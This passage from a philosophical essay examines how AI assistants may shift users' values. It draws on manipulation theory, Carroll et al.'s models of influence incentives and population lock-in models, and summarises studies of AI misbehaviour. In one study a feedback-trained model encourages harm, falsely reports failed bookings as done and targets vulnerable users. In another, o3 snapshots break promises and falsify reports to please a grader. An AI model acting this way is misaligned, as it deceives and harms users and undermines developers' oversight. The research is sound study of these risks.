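The teacher does surprisingly badly. School is compulsory, and a bored fourteen-year-old can't yet judge the case for reading poetry. Teachers of young children even leave out facts because the children would draw false conclusions from them. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, defends this practice, arguing that respect for autonomy matters less with young children and that years of teaching should equip them to judge the teaching for themselves.

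An advertisement can meet more of the criteria for legitimate influence than the teacher does. The Marlboro man gave nobody a reason to smoke, but viewers knew that a company was selling them something, and they could turn the page. Yet most parents would rather their children got their tastes from the teacher. So we can't judge an influence just by counting the criteria it meets. The teacher, unlike the advertisement, makes the pupil better able to examine the influence.

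A therapist's client has asked to change, so the therapist's influence clearly satisfies a preference-change preference. Christman adds that if people need therapy before they can reflect on their own motives, they can't be autonomous without it. The danger is that a client may change because of pressure. The encyclopedia describes a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. Similarly, a client might leave a marriage because staying would upset the therapist.

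The hardest case is an assistant that only chooses which considerations to mention. Breakey's paper is about people who do this. In one example, Anna is arguing with Bob about abortion and knows some facts about fetal development that would make him wary of her position. She thinks that would be a mistake, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*. It requires that the persuader sincerely believes the thesis and deliberately withholds true information that the other person might count against it, when that person has no compelling reason to expect this. Everything Anna says may be true and relevant, but Bob can't protect himself by thinking harder, because the manipulation has affected the information he would reason from. The manipulation would also fail if she told him what she was doing.

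Marta's assistant might have done to her roughly what Anna did to Bob, but perhaps nobody intended the lopsided emphasis. If so, Breakey's definition does not apply. Breakey also allows persuaders to put their best points first when time is short, but this excuse is weaker in long or repeated discussions, and Marta's lasted two years. Michael Klenk's account fits such systems better. He thinks manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which someone influences another person without caring whether the method reveals any reasons to them. A company that tuned an assistant only for repeat visits would meet that description even if it had no view about Marta's career.

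Developers can fairly reply that every answer has to leave something out, but they can still be at fault for how they select what to include. The encyclopedia entry counters a similar defence of nudges with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse Jones when he uses the crush to shove a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. A developer is more at fault if it has measured a slant in its selection and left it in place.

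### The objection from upbringing

Nobody chooses their parents, first language or childhood religion. Children absorb values before they can assess the reasons for them, and can hardly resist. Upbringing and culture therefore seem less legitimate than most advertising by the four criteria. Either upbringing is illegitimate, in which case hardly anyone's values are their own and an assistant's influence is not a special problem, or it is legitimate and the criteria must be wrong.

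Christman grants that no person is self-made. One reply is to adopt a less demanding standard for autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates *basic* autonomy, which any plausible theory must grant to most adults, from *ideal* autonomy, which perhaps nobody attains. Most adults who think about how they learned to share their toys find nothing to resist, so they pass Christman's test. Some upbringings rightly fail it. For example, people who leave a sect often say that their childhood values were never really theirs.

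A second reply is that upbringing is what makes a child able to judge influences at all. A two-year-old has no considered outlook for parents to bypass, and will never have one unless somebody teaches them to speak, compare and doubt. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman 2025) mentions the related idea of social "scaffolding", the surroundings and technology that people need to develop and maintain autonomy. Marta already had a considered outlook when she first opened the assistant, so her case differs from a child's. But the reply won't cover children who grow up talking to assistants, because for them the assistant is part of the scaffolding.

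Loosening the criteria so that a normal upbringing passes also creates a problem, because whatever becomes normal will then tend to pass. The encyclopedia entry on autonomy raises a similar worry about oppression, which can taint people's reflective judgements about themselves as much as their everyday choices.

### Why individual approval does not add up

Suppose Marta's choir has 24 singers and needs at least 20. Over two years, five of them consult AI assistants, become more ambitious and move away for better jobs. Their changes meet every criterion for legitimate influence on an individual, and all five approve of how they changed. But the other 19, who have not changed, lose their choir, and nobody asked them.

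People also disagree about what their town should encourage. Imagine three neighbours with these rankings:

- community, achievement, leisure
- achievement, leisure, community
- leisure, community, achievement

Suppose two of three neighbours rank community above achievement, two rank achievement above leisure, and two rank leisure above community. Majority voting then produces a cycle in which each option loses to another, even though each neighbour is consistent and sincere. This is Condorcet's paradox, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet a short list of mild conditions in every case. So even if we knew exactly what each person endorses on reflection, we could not work out from that alone what their town endorses.

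A society's approval of AI assistants can also rise over time without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 40 per cent of people who grew up without assistants approve of how assistants have changed their society, against 90 per cent of those who grew up with them. When the second group is a fifth of the population, overall approval is 50 per cent. When it is four fifths, approval is 80 per cent. The problem is that the new majority judges assistants by values the assistants helped to form. Marta remembers her old life, but people raised with assistants have no earlier life without them to remember, and if everyone uses similar systems, they may not have neighbours who live differently either.

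Their approval may still have value. People who grew up literate approve of literacy, and they are right to. But a harmful change could produce the same figures, so we cannot tell from the figures whether a change was good or harmful. It would help to know whether the new majority can still state the old objections fairly, and whether people who still hold those objections can live by them. Requiring every citizen to endorse the change after deep reflection would be too demanding. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman examines the worry that political legitimacy already seems to require more self-knowledge than most citizens have.

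### Fair principles and varied lives

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that people should look for fair principles for AI that those with different moral beliefs can each accept, perhaps for different reasons. He opposes trying to find the true moral theory and build it into AI, because even someone who found it could not convince everybody by evidence and argument, and would end up imposing it.

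Gabriel considers three ways to choose principles for AI. First, people might already agree on enough, for instance on human rights. But a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they used words such as "fairness" to mean different things, and that companies had written the largest share of them. Second, people could ask what they would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want safety, human control and no large gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Ammann uses the same device to argue that they would protect everyone's freedom to develop new values, since any of them might turn out to need it. Third, people could decide democratically, since discussion and voting can give principles an authority that good arguments alone do not.

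I would put most weight on the veil of ignorance, because someone who might turn out to be any of the 24 singers has to consider those left behind. But none of the routes fully escapes the problem that the system shapes the people who judge it. Gabriel wants an agreement to be stable, meaning that people go on affirming the principles after seeing them in practice. If the practice shapes the people, we would expect stability from both good principles and successful indoctrination. Gabriel does warn against tying AI too closely to present morality, since earlier societies accepted grave injustices without noticing.

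John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that because people are fallible, they need different "experiments of living" to find out which ways of life are worthwhile, just as they need different opinions to find out what is true. Mill also thought that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. He complained that his contemporaries increasingly read and listened to the same things and went to the same places, and warned that people who stop seeing diversity soon become unable to imagine it. On this argument, if legitimate influence changed everyone in the same direction, and everyone was glad of the change, society would still lose something, including its means of discovering that the direction was wrong.

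Some people would go further and object to *any* deliberate steering of values, even towards good ones. Under Ammann's standard of legitimacy, it would be wrong to press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless some process let each person back out. Breakey argues that even a demonstrably better reasoner has no right to run someone else's life, because each person's ability to reason is for governing their own, and this applies to steering values too. The objection grows stronger with the power of whoever does the steering.

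The objection is too broad if it rules out all deliberate influence on people's values. Schools deliberately teach honesty, and friends try to make each other braver. A developer that has measured how its assistant affects people's priorities can't avoid steering either, since leaving the assistant unchanged is now also a choice. The objection is more convincing against steering that is secret, aims at particular values and reaches millions of people at once. A developer might instead try only to help users reflect, by pointing out what an answer omitted or asking what else matters to them. That seems much easier to defend, but it is not neutral, because it favours self-direction over tradition and conformity, which are opposite it on Schwartz's circle of values. A religious community that prizes obedience could reasonably say that an assistant which keeps inviting its children to question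 everything is steering them.

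## Why a system trained on human approval may gain by changing people

Developers can influence people's values without intending to. Suppose a company only wants to satisfy its users, and trains its system to earn high ratings from them. The system can do this by giving users more of what they want, or by making them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues studied when a system gains from the second method, using a mathematical model small enough to check by hand.

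### Adding a changeable person to the model

Computer scientists usually describe a system that acts repeatedly as a *Markov decision process*. This description consists of the situations the system can encounter, the actions it can take, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that search for such policies by trial and error.

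In chess the reward function stays the same because a win always counts as a win. When a person supplies the reward, the function can change, and the system's own actions may change it. Carroll and colleagues therefore add the person's *cognitive state* to the model, meaning everything that affects how they would evaluate a step, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The result is a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process. The same step can now have several scores, one for each cognitive state, and the mathematics doesn't determine which score a developer should use.

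A cognitive state includes more than a person's values. Someone who has just eaten will rate an offer of breakfast lower, even though their values haven't changed. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count such cases as changes in reward, but they concede that current methods of learning what people want mix appetite, belief and preference. An incentive to change someone's reward function may therefore be an incentive to change only their mood.

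In this model, a situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. There is an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by the chosen objective makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had always done nothing. This definition includes side effects. For example, a system rewarded purely for acting at random would have an influence incentive if random actions happened to change people. Tom Everitt and co-authors had earlier used a narrower definition, which covers only cases where the system would gain from controlling the person's state itself.

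### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing lets him return to his old self. He rates the two actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's old self | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

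Before becoming a believer, Bob would want the system never to show him the content, even if he somehow came to believe. As a believer, he would want the system always to show it, even if he stopped believing. It is therefore unclear which policy is right.

Now suppose the developer simply adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them.

| Horizon | Total if the system always does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy content |
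|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob produces a higher total when the horizon is at least three steps, because the total counts his objection only on the first step and his approval on every later one. Bob as he was before the influence would have given the ten-step policy −1,000. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise this kind of total, because every click comes from users as they are at that moment.

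Their Theorem 1 extends the point beyond Bob. It covers a person with two possible reward functions and an action that permanently changes the first into the second. If the system can get even a slightly higher long-run average reward after taking that action than it can without ever taking it, then over a long enough horizon every best policy includes the change. The change loses a finite amount of reward, while the gain keeps accumulating. If complaints about the change take away 1,000 points and the change then adds one point a step, the total gain exceeds the loss soon after the thousandth step.

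The theorem assumes a finite number of situations, no element of chance and no way to return to an earlier situation. (Bob can go back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, although the calculation for his case gives the same result.) It also assumes that ratings from before and after the change are on the same scale. More importantly, it assumes that the changed person is easier to please. Only observation can establish whether people do become easier to please, and after which kinds of change.

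### Why a short horizon is not a cure

A system that looked only one step ahead would leave the old Bob alone, because a reward of 10 is higher than one of −100. Some researchers have therefore proposed training systems to be *myopic*, meaning that they maximise only the next step's reward.

A myopic system can still change people for the worse, as clickbait shows. Suppose a trusting reader rates an honest headline 5 and a misleading one 8, but a single misleading headline leaves the reader disillusioned, and disillusioned readers rate everything 1. A myopic system picks the misleading headline because it considers only the immediate rating, even though it gains nothing from the reader's disillusionment. Over ten steps, starting with a misleading headline earns 17 in total (one 8 and nine 1s), while ten honest headlines earn 50. A system with the longer horizon therefore has reason to start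 honestly, though its best plan is to stay honest for nine steps and mislead on the tenth, for a total of 53.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly because of clickbait. But a longer horizon also lets a system learn slower strategies, such as gradually making viewing compulsive, that it couldn't discover if its training only accounted for the next video. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

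It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the *whole session*, and the company regularly retrains the predictor on the resulting sessions. The recommender plans only one step ahead, but its prediction already includes the video's effect on later viewing. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this routine reaches the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning.

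### Eight answers to whose ratings should count

If adding up ratings as they come in is a bad objective, a developer needs another. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, *r*(θ, *t*) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ would give step *t*. The person starts in state θ₀, is in θₜ at step *t*, and ends in θₕ after the last step. P₀ is the probability of a state if the system always did nothing, and Σ is the sum over all steps.

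| Objective | What the system maximises | Whose ratings count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*) | The person at each moment | Converts Bob once the horizon reaches three steps |
| Final reward | Σ *r*(θₕ, *t*) | The person at the end | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one, because his objection never counts |
| Initial reward | Σ *r*(θ₀, *t*) | The person at the start | Locks in first wishes, and can make the later person miserable |
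| Natural shifts reward | Σ of *r*(θ, *t*) averaged over θ with weights P₀(θₜ = θ) | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that course, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*), using only policies under which θ develops as under P₀ | The person at each moment, uninfluenced | Forbids good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
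| Myopic reward | *r*(θₜ, *t*) for the next step alone | The person now | Chooses clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r*(θ\*, *t*) | One chosen self, θ\* | Somebody has to choose θ\*, and serving it can turn the person into someone else |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: total reward at least as high as under inaction for every θ, with no further gain possible for one θ except at another's expense | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

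Even initial reward, which looks safest because a system has no obvious reason to change wishes it will go on serving regardless, can favor changing people. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his wishes. If he later stops believing the theories by chance, the best policy is to draw him back in. Recording his wishes again every few months may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot that started from a client's unhealthy thought patterns would encourage them in the same way. The objective can also turn people into someone different from who they were at the start. Serving the first ambition of Parfit's would-be poet turns him into a poet who rates each further step at −10.

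Standard human feedback training for language models does not fit neatly into any row. It is myopic if each whole answer counts as one step, but it resembles final reward if each fragment of text counts as a step, because raters judge the answer after it has influenced them. In the second case, flattery, a confident tone and leaving out awkward facts can all raise the score.

### When caution permits only inaction

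Carroll and colleagues devised the last objective. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires that every self the person could become find the system's policy at least as good as having no system. "Pareto" refers to the tie-break among policies that pass, which discards a policy if another is better for one self and no worse for the others. The UD test generalises Pettigrew's test for nudges, which says a person should approve of a nudge both before and after it.

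It works well in some cases, such as when Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career without deciding which future Taylor is right.

Bob's case shows how easily the test can rule out an action. The old Bob ranks being shown any conspiracy content below inaction, so he vetoes it, whatever the converted Bob would say. Inaction always passes because it can't rank below itself. Every self a person could become has a veto, including selves that only manipulation could produce, so in a realistic setting at least one would object to almost any advice. Carroll and colleagues suggest that where only inaction passes, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

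But leaving people alone isn't always kind. Diana is lying on the sofa scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being left alone +10 and a nudge −100. After a workout, she rates nudges +100 and being left alone −100, even for days when she is tired. Bob's numbers are the same. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the video system to leave Bob alone, though nudging Diana risks being paternalistic. Any objective computed only from the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so adding a ninth formula of this kind to the existing eight wouldn't help.

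One objection is that the model does not separately represent people's preferences about being changed, which Franklin and colleagues described as "preference-change preferences". If Diana signed up for a trainer because she wanted someone to push her, and Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs, that difference could settle both cases. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the gap but doubt that developers could collect all such preferences. They are probably right about a general assistant that people consult about anything, but the developers of an exercise app could simply ask users.

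### The choice of numbers and the missing baseline

Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's ratings, and different ratings would change the result. If the old Bob rated the first video at −1,000, influence would become worthwhile at the thirteenth step instead of the third. If the converted Bob rated further videos at only 5, it would never become worthwhile. So a stronger objection means that a system must plan further ahead for influence to be worthwhile, but whether it ever is depends on how satisfied the person is afterwards. The examples show that an objective can go wrong, but not how often it does.

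Summing real-time rewards, like averaging Marta's ratings, assumes that a point from one self is worth a point from another. A defender of real-time reward needs this assumption to argue that, if the ratings are correct, the system should convert Bob because the new Bob would be far more satisfied than the old one ever was. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the assumption leads to a very odd result. Before any influence, a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Afterwards they rate inaction 25 and influence 20. Both selves want the system to leave them alone. Yet over three steps, constant inaction earns 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The objective favors influencing the person, against the preference of both selves, because the changed self rates both actions higher.

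The old Bob could not protect himself by exaggerating his −100 so that it grew with the horizon, because the converted Bob could then exaggerate too, and they would keep outdoing each other without end.

Another difficulty is defining the "do nothing" baseline, because a feed has to show something in some order. Researchers have compared recommender systems with reverse chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommender systems and no platform at all. Whether a system counts as influencing anyone can depend on which baseline they use. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as the default and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, switching to honest news would count as influence. Silence is no clearer a baseline for an assistant, since the user might otherwise ask a friend, a search engine or a rival assistant.

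This weakens some parts of the framework more than others. The definition of an influence incentive, natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all need a baseline. Bob's totals under real-time reward depend only on the two actions and his ratings of them, so someone who rejects every proposed baseline still has to explain why a developer should want the total of 800.

### From incentive to behaviour

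A system may never learn that changing people would improve its performance. Krueger and co-authors, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), distinguish three stages. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system does it. Theorem 1 concerns only whether an incentive is present. Myopic training can keep an incentive hidden, although other features of training may reveal it by accident. When a system does not pursue an incentive, it is hard to know whether the incentive was hidden or the system was too weak, so Krueger and co-authors built "unit tests", environments so simple that a system will pursue any incentive revealed to it.

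In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell trained a model to predict, before deployment, how a recommendation policy would shift users' preferences. They then penalised policies for shifts outside a range they defined as safe. In tests with simulated users, the penalised systems stayed much closer to that range than the others, which shows that the method can work when people change in the ways the simulation assumes. The researchers note that there is no ground truth for real preferences to check against.

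Language models gave a more vivid demonstration. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users, other language models gave its answers a thumbs up or down on the users' behalf, and the researchers trained it on that feedback and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, in four settings:

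- In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or use violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
- When users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- On political questions, it agreed with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

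The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users respond favourably to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and treated everyone else properly. Such behaviour would hardly affect an average over all users.

Not all of this is evidence that systems change people. The simulated therapy users already wanted encouragement and the simulated political users already had their opinions, so the model only had to cater to them. The model did change users' beliefs in the booking setting and their decisions in the smoking setting, and these results are closer to Carroll's argument. But the researchers call the smoking set-up unrealistic, because users who made the harmful choice had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation higher. Conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many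 as ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so the study could not test for the gradual changes that Theorem 1 gives reason to worry about.

The researchers first tried to reduce the harm by making safety examples up to three quarters of the training data. The model still encouraged harm in therapy conversations, but it scored better on public tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Next they had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for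 the user's own good.

No real people took part in the study, and only records of real use can show how often people reward conversations that harm them. Williams and colleagues point out that their result holds even if only a small minority of users do so. They also cite a study by Wen and co-authors in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

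*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether such training leaves a model aiming to please its *grader*, the automated process that scores its output during training, or to do what its developers want. Both aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers gave copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two roles. Stating the grader's wishes in a prompt would have worked less well, because models can recognise a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users *because* graders would reward that.

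The team applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
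|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The invented documents did not make the late snapshot dishonest, since it broke its promise about as often before reading them. Believing that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour, even though it now also believed that OpenAI's leadership did not want it. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

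With the same kind of invented documents, the study mainly tested which authority a model followed when two disagreed about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference as training went on, while its choices between users, leadership and a fictitious EU law changed comparatively little. The team separately examined several other explanations, including that later snapshots were simply better at absorbing documents, and found that none adequately accounted for the increase. The trend was clear on some evaluations and doubtful on others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

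The grader in this study was software, and the model could not change what the grader rewarded. The results are therefore evidence about whom a model ends up serving, and only indirect evidence about whether it will change people. They partly answer the objection that a model may have an incentive without acting on it, because during capability training this model became more inclined, on some of the tasks tested, to do what it predicted the grader would reward. Whether this tendency extends beyond such tasks is still unknown. If it extended to seeking approval from people whose preferences the model can alter, the model could gain by changing them, like the system that shows Bob his videos.

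## Models of whole populations that share AI systems

Carroll and colleagues' model contains one system and one person, Bob. Real assistants have huge numbers of users, who influence one another and whose writing and clicks help train the next version. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on a society for thirty years, so some researchers write equations for how people and AI systems change each other and work out the long-term results. They mostly choose the numbers in these equations instead of measuring them. The results show what follows from a set of assumptions, and readers have to judge separately whether the assumptions are true.

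### Assistants with an outdated picture of the user

Carroll and colleagues worried about systems that push people towards new values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study the opposite risk, that a personal assistant keeps drawing people back to their old ones. Suppose Marta's town is ageing, so each year its residents do a little better if they give more weight to community. Marta notices this and starts to change. But her assistant learned her values when she was more ambitious, and its advice still reflects them.

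Let *V* be the weight Marta gives to community, *E* the weight that would serve her best in present circumstances, *M* the assistant's estimate of *V*, and *F* the average among the people she knows. At each step,

*V*ₜ₊₁ = *V*ₜ + noise + *s*(*F*ₜ − *V*ₜ) + *w*(*E*ₜ − *V*ₜ) + *a*(*M*ₜ − *V*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + *l*(*V*ₜ − *M*ₜ)

The noise term represents Marta's own exploration. Every other term closes a fixed fraction of a gap. Her friends pull her towards their average with strength *s*, she learns what works from experience at rate *w*, and the assistant pulls her towards its stored picture with strength *a* while updating that picture at rate *l*.

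If *E* rises by *v* at every step and we leave out the noise and the friends, *E*, *V* and *M* eventually all rise at the same speed, with fixed distances between them.

1. The picture rises by *l*(*V* − *M*) per step. This must equal *v*, so the picture trails Marta by *v*/*l*.
2. Marta gains *w*(*E* − *V*) per step from experience, and the assistant takes back *a* times the distance in step 1, or *av*/*l*. What remains must also equal *v*, so *w*(*E* − *V*) = *v* + *av*/*l*.
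3. Dividing by *w* gives her lag behind her circumstances: *E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*l*).

The paper gives the lag as (*a* + *l*)*v*/(*lw*), which is the same expression. With *v* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1 and *l* = 0.05, the lag is 0.1 if the assistant has no pull (*a* = 0) and 0.5 if *a* = 0.2.

| Assistant | Marta's lag |
|---|---|
| No pull | 0.1 |
| Pull of 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pull of 0.2, but the picture updates four times as fast | 0.2 |
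| Pull of 0.2, and half of what Marta learns about her circumstances comes filtered through the assistant's picture of her | 1.2 |

The last row uses an extended model in which people rely on assistants for information as well as advice. Filtering both slows Marta's learning and strengthens the pull.

Marta may not notice any of this. She can compare the assistant's picture of her with herself, but the distance between them is *v*/*l* = 0.2 whether the pull is strong or weak. In the model, people use an assistant less as that distance grows. With the paper's default settings, she would keep using hers about 82 per cent of the time in both the first two rows. Tomašev and colleagues use the term *trust trap* for this situation, in which the user and the assistant stay close to each other while both fall behind.

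They also prove that, in a steadily changing world, a stronger pull always leaves people less well adapted. They call the pull "alignment strength", and concede in a footnote that the usage may not be standard. The term is easy to misread, because an assistant that did exactly what Marta asked and had no effect on her values would have a pull of zero, however well aligned it was in the ordinary sense. The experiments they cite show language models moving people towards positions that the experimenters had chosen, which does not establish that assistants pull people towards their own past.

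### Shocks, friends and developers

The team also simulated 1,000 users, each with values on 60 dimensions, and then suddenly changed which values would serve them best. Users took longer to recover when the pull was stronger, and recovery was very slow when the pull was above 0.25 and the update rate was below 0.1. In one run of 150 steps with an extreme shock, users with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

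The paper calls this value lock-in, where a set of values persists because the ways of revising it have weakened. But the basic equations produce only a delay, because the paper's stability proof shows that the effects of a single shock die away. With the numbers used for Marta, closing nine tenths of the gap after a sudden change takes 22 steps without the assistant's pull and 133 with it. A step has no fixed length, so 133 steps could be four months or more than a lifetime.

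The delay does more damage if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose laws, schools and workplaces move a tenth of the way toward the average person's values at every step. Because people lag behind, they slow their institutions too. If assistants have no pull, society then changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, and if the pull is 0.2, it changes at a sixth of that speed.

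If everyone faces the same changes, friends' influences on one another cancel out and the average lag stays the same. Friends still help people who explore a lot, because averaging with others smooths out each person's random errors. But when circumstances differ, friends can pull people away from the values that suit them. If one community is best served by a value of +1 and another by −1, and each pulls on the other with strength 0.05, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5. This result depends on who meets whom. In another simulation, users regularly swapped their contacts for the ten people most similar to them, and the groups stayed distinct. An assistant's outdated picture of a user matters more when that user is well connected, because the lag spreads to everyone they influence.

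Developers can produce the same convergence even if the communities have no contact. In another extension, each assistant's picture of its user is also drawn towards a fixed set of values written by the developer. With Marta's numbers, the communities again end at +0.5 and −0.5 if this pull is as strong as the assistant's learning from its user and the developer's values are at 0, midway between the two communities. If the developer's values are instead those of the first community, its members stay at +1 while the second community moves from −1 to 0. Unlike the lag from an outdated picture, this shift persists even when circumstances stop changing, so it is a better candidate for real lock-in. It also makes it more important whose values the developer chose.

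In all these results, distance from *E* counts as failure, which assumes that circumstances determine a best set of values. That is sometimes reasonable, but by this standard Elster's fox, which decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour, has adapted perfectly. So has someone who stops caring about free speech in a country where caring has become dangerous, though a lag of 0.5 could be better for that person. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an anchor to the past might protect people when change is harmful.

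The same assumption affects the proposed remedy, an assistant that weakens its pull and updates its picture faster whenever the user has fallen behind. In the equations, the assistant detects this by measuring the distance between *V* and *E*. A real assistant and its developer would need some substitute for that measurement, and the developer would have to decide which users' values were out of date. Updating the picture faster for everyone avoids that judgement, but the researchers warn that this may make the system oscillate.

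### Hearing one's own opinion as a second opinion

Lock-in can also arise without any stored picture of the user, if people and a chatbot mistake each other's views for independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of *N* members (one chatbot and *N* − 1 people) trying to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how much a homework club improves pupils' results.

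At each step, every person makes a noisy observation. They tell the chatbot their current estimate and how sure they are of it, and the chatbot combines all the estimates and reports the result to everyone. Each person then treats this report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimate. At the next step, the chatbot also treats the estimates it has just influenced as new evidence.

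How far this goes depends on two trust weights. Let *h* be the chatbot's trust in each person and *m* each person's trust in the chatbot. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. Confidence that travels from people to the chatbot and back is multiplied by *h*, then by *m*, and by *N* − 1 because the chatbot adds up that many people. If (*N* − 1)*hm* is less than 1, the echo fades and new observations win. If it is greater than 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, so the earliest observations end up fixing the answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold the probability of settling on the true value is zero. (The theorem as printed refers to people's private estimates, which rest on their own observations alone and do approach the truth. The proof concerns the combined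 estimates.)

With *N* = 101, the product exceeds the threshold when both trust weights are above 0.1. If both are 0.15, the product is 100 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25, and old confidence more than doubles on every round trip. The team ran 15 simulations at each of several settings. The estimates approached the truth when the product was 0.9, but every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

The theorem gives no minimum size for the error, so the false value can be very close to the true one. If people's first errors are independent, as the model assumes, most of them cancel out when the chatbot combines the estimates. A hundred people might then become far too certain of a figure that is still closer to the truth than most of their first guesses. The danger is greater when everyone starts with the same mistake, for instance because they all read the same false report.

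The threshold may also be harder to cross with a billion users than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of five million may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot averages people's confidence instead of adding it up, *h* is 1/(*N* − 1) and the size of the group cancels out. The product then exceeds 1 only if *m* does, which means that people trust the chatbot's report more than their own judgement. Whether training on user data is more like adding or averaging is an open question, so it is unclear how much the number of users matters.

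An appendix extends the theorem to cases where trust changes slowly, as long as the combined trust stays above the threshold throughout. The extension therefore doesn't cover the case where people notice that the chatbot is repeating their own opinions and stop believing it.

The theorem is harder to apply to values than to beliefs. Lock-in, as the theorem defines it, is a failure to find a true answer, and if values depend on people's attitudes, there may be no such answer to a question like how much community matters. The mechanism can still operate, because Marta could mistake an echo of her own view for the considered opinion of many others and become surer of it than her reasons justify. But without a true answer, the theorem provides no standard by which the group's final view is wrong. If different values suit different people, any shared answer would be wrong for many of them, so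 agreement could be the error. That problem is different from the one in the proof and closer to the case of the two communities that settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

### From equations to conversations

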